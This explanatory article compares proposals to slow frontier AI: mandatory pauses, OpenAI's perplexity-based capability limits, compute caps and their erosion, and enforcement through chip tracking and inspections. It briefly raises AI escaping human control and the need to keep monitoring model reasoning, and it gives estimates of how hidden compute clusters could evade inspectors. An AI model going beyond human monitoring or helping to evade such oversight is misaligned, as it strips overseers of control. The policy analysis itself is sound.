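Suppose a lab finishes a model every 40 days and each model does all the work of building the next. A mandatory wait of 60 to 90 days would stretch each cycle to 100 to 130 days, slowing self-improvement to about a third to two-fifths of its former speed. The effect today would be smaller, because people still direct the research and could use the previous model during the wait. A lab might also try to avoid the rule by improving its models in steps too small to count as "significantly more capable".

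In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman propose "evolving limits" on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people. Society could raise these limits as safety methods and human abilities improve. They also propose requiring developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold. For the first threshold, the main requirement would be that people can still monitor what the model is doing. Altman and Brockman think even a perfectly aligned AI could be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding.

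Both proposals therefore limit capability instead of compute. Amodei asks Congress to enforce the limits, while OpenAI does not specify what governments should do or what would happen to a company that ignored the limits.

### Perplexity as a yardstick

OpenAI wants to base its thresholds on perplexity, used alongside other tests. Perplexity comes from the loss, the pre-training measure of how badly a model predicts the next token:

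perplexity = e^loss

A perplexity of 2 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing between two equally likely tokens. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki published the loss, or log-perplexity, of several OpenAI models. Assuming natural logarithms, which are standard, one can convert these figures:

| Model or stage | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability given to the right token |
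|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 | 40% |
| Model that began solving open mathematics problems | 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% |
| Range where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 | about 50% |

Pachocki doesn't know what those further abilities will be. He proposes that developers agree on a first limit and not cross it until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to today's method of reading a model's written reasoning. But he gave no date and no number for the limit, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

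A perplexity cap has an advantage over a compute cap, because perplexity falls when a lab finds a better pre-training method as well as when it adds chips. A lab can also estimate perplexity before a large run by extrapolating from smaller ones. A METR employee, speaking for himself, thought perplexity was much better than compute alone for pacing, since much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently.

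Loss is much harder to compare across companies. OpenAI measured the values in the table on its internal code, which other labs don't have. Chinchilla's loss on ordinary text was about 1.97, twice the table's value for GPT-3.5, but code is usually easier to predict than ordinary text, so one can't conclude much from the difference.

Labs also divide text into tokens differently. If one model treats a word as a single token and gives it a probability of 25%, its loss is 1.39. If another splits the word into two tokens and gives each a probability of 50%, it also gives the whole word a probability of 25%, but its loss per token is only 0.69. Labs could correct for this by measuring the loss per character. They would still need a shared set of texts that none of their models had seen in training, and someone to check that a lab near the limit wasn't misreporting its loss in its own favor.

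Even a perfectly comparable perplexity score would miss much of the progress in AI capabilities. Mowshowitz observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, have nearly the same perplexity. Most of the progress between them came from reasoning and other post-training, which Pachocki agrees perplexity leaves out. A limit slightly below GPT-4's perplexity would have allowed nearly all of that progress.

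Perplexity also has an unknown floor, set by the irreducible part of the loss. As models approach it, a small drop in perplexity could mean a large gain in ability, so regulators would need to make the steps between limits smaller and smaller without knowing how close the models were to the floor.

### How fast a cap loosens

A fixed cap on training runs gets weaker as methods improve. Suppose a law caps every run at 10²⁶ FLOP. The table shows what that run would be worth in today's terms if methods become 3 or 10 times as efficient each year, two of the estimates for recent progress, and how low the cap would have to go to keep capability at its original level:

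| Years | Capped run is worth (3 times a year) | Capped run is worth (10 times a year) | Cap needed (3 times a year) | Cap needed (10 times a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| 1 | 3 × 10²⁶ | 10²⁷ | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ |
| 2 | 9 × 10²⁶ | 10²⁸ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁴ |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10²⁷ | 10²⁹ | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 10²³ |

At the faster rate, the cap would have to fall below GPT-3's training compute within three years. About 20 H100s could do a run of that size in 100 days.

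The cap would still slow progress for as long as governments could enforce it. Without a cap, training compute grows about 4.2-fold a year, in addition to the gains from better methods. If better methods triple effective compute each year, a hundredfold gain would take 1.8 years without the cap and 4.2 years with it. If they increase it tenfold each year, the same gain would take 1.2 years without the cap and 2 years with it, a delay of only about nine months.

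These figures assume that the cap doesn't affect the search for better methods. If many methods work only at large scale, progress under a cap would be slower, but it could also be faster because labs would put more effort into efficiency. Pachocki thinks an "avalanche" of advances in pre-training is conceivable as soon as 2027, once AI systems become as useful in that research as they have been in mathematics.

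A limit on all capability research, the option Amodei passed over, would probably slow progress more, because labs use most of their research compute to test new methods. If it cut the yearly improvement in methods from tenfold to threefold, the hundredfold gain under the cap would take 4.2 years instead of 2. Such a limit might matter even more once AI does most of the research. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic thinks available compute would almost entirely determine the pace of progress if AI could fully improve itself.

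### Who reaches a dangerous ability, and when

Better methods help all developers, but not equally. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown distinguish two effects. As the cost of a given level of capability falls, more developers can afford to reach it (the access effect), and each developer can reach a higher level on the same budget (the performance effect). The largest investors therefore still tend to reach new abilities first, and others follow.

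A cap on training runs would delay leading labs more than small developers. Suppose a dangerous ability takes 10²⁸ FLOP to train with today's methods, and better methods cut that requirement by a factor of 10 each year. If a leading lab can afford 10²⁷ FLOP, a small developer can afford 10²⁵, and their budgets stay fixed, the lab reaches the ability in one year and the small developer in three. If a law caps runs at 10²⁶ FLOP, the lab needs two years, but the small developer still needs three because its runs are already below the cap.

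In this example, the cap delays the first dangerous model by a year and halves the time between its arrival and wider access. The delay is valuable if the main fear is that a leading lab loses control of its model. But the shorter gap gives governments and companies less time to study the ability and build defenses, which is a drawback if the main fear is misuse by many people. The cap might also delay the small developer if that developer depends on copying the leader's methods or training on the output of the leader's models.

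### How long governments could enforce a limit

According to Barnett's paper, a serious limit would require states to ban training runs above a threshold, move all large clusters into monitored data centers, track new chips, and restrict research that makes the threshold less effective. Rival countries would have to be able to verify all this. People could keep using existing models, because the plan assumes governments act before anyone trains a catastrophically dangerous one.

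The paper gives no date by which governments must act. It says there may be no recognizable point of no return, since nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many or what a model will be able to do before someone trains it. But it cites estimates that methods improve 3 to 60 times a year, and one can use these for a rough calculation. Suppose inspectors can find any cluster of 1,000 H100s but miss smaller ones, and a dangerous model takes 10²⁸ FLOP with today's methods. A hidden cluster just below that size could train one in 100 days after about:

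| Yearly improvement in methods | Time until a hidden cluster is enough |
|---|---|
| 3 times | 7 years |
| 10 times | 3.3 years |
| 60 times | 1.9 years |

Developers could shorten these times by linking several hidden clusters, a technique that companies continue to improve and publish. Barnett therefore thinks governments would probably have to restrict some AI research if they wanted to delay AI progress by more than a few months. Relatively few people can advance frontier AI research, so a government could interview them regularly about their work. These interviews would achieve much less if AI systems could do the research themselves.

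Barnett classifies some failures as easier to repair than others. States that refuse inspections may later change their minds, and regaining control of scattered chips is difficult but possible. Undoing an improvement in methods or the creation of a dangerous model is almost impossible. He recommends cheap preparations now, such as building location tracking into new chips, renting computing power to small users instead of selling them chips, and keeping the supply chain concentrated.

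Barnett works at MIRI, whose leaders want to halt the development of superintelligence, so he is likely to favor early action. But tracking chips would be useful under almost any of the limits discussed here and would leave the decision about whether to slow down for later.

### The case against caps

The usual objection is that an American cap wouldn't bind China. Hot Air, a conservative opinion site, argues that this makes pacing impossible and that a cap would in practice reserve the market for large American companies. It quotes a report that the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro scores only 0.6 points below GPT-6 Astra on one index. It also argues that Nvidia's chips are becoming less of a bottleneck as alternatives appear.

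Barnett agrees that lasting restraint would have to be international. He thinks it could start with an agreement between the United States and China, and points to the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's nuclear sites despite deep distrust. Amodei would rather protect the American lead. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that he wants to block exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China and end China's remote access to data centers. Mowshowitz thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei says, which would leave more room for a slowdown.

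The objection that limits protect large companies applies more to capability thresholds than to compute caps. A cap on training runs restricts the biggest spenders most, because it stops them from buying larger runs. Capability thresholds require mandatory tests and outside evaluators, a fixed cost that Anthropic can absorb more easily than a new competitor can. Exempting small developers would help, though the exemption would have to end once methods improved enough for them to train dangerous models.

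A cap only on training runs would also let chips accumulate, which could produce a jump when the cap ends. It would stop large runs that might be harmless or useful, unless regulators approved exceptions for narrow scientific models.

Other critics think Amodei's plan is too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently. Regulators would still need a test for superintelligence to enforce a ban, and they couldn't apply it until the system existed. They would probably have to limit compute to stop such a system from being built.
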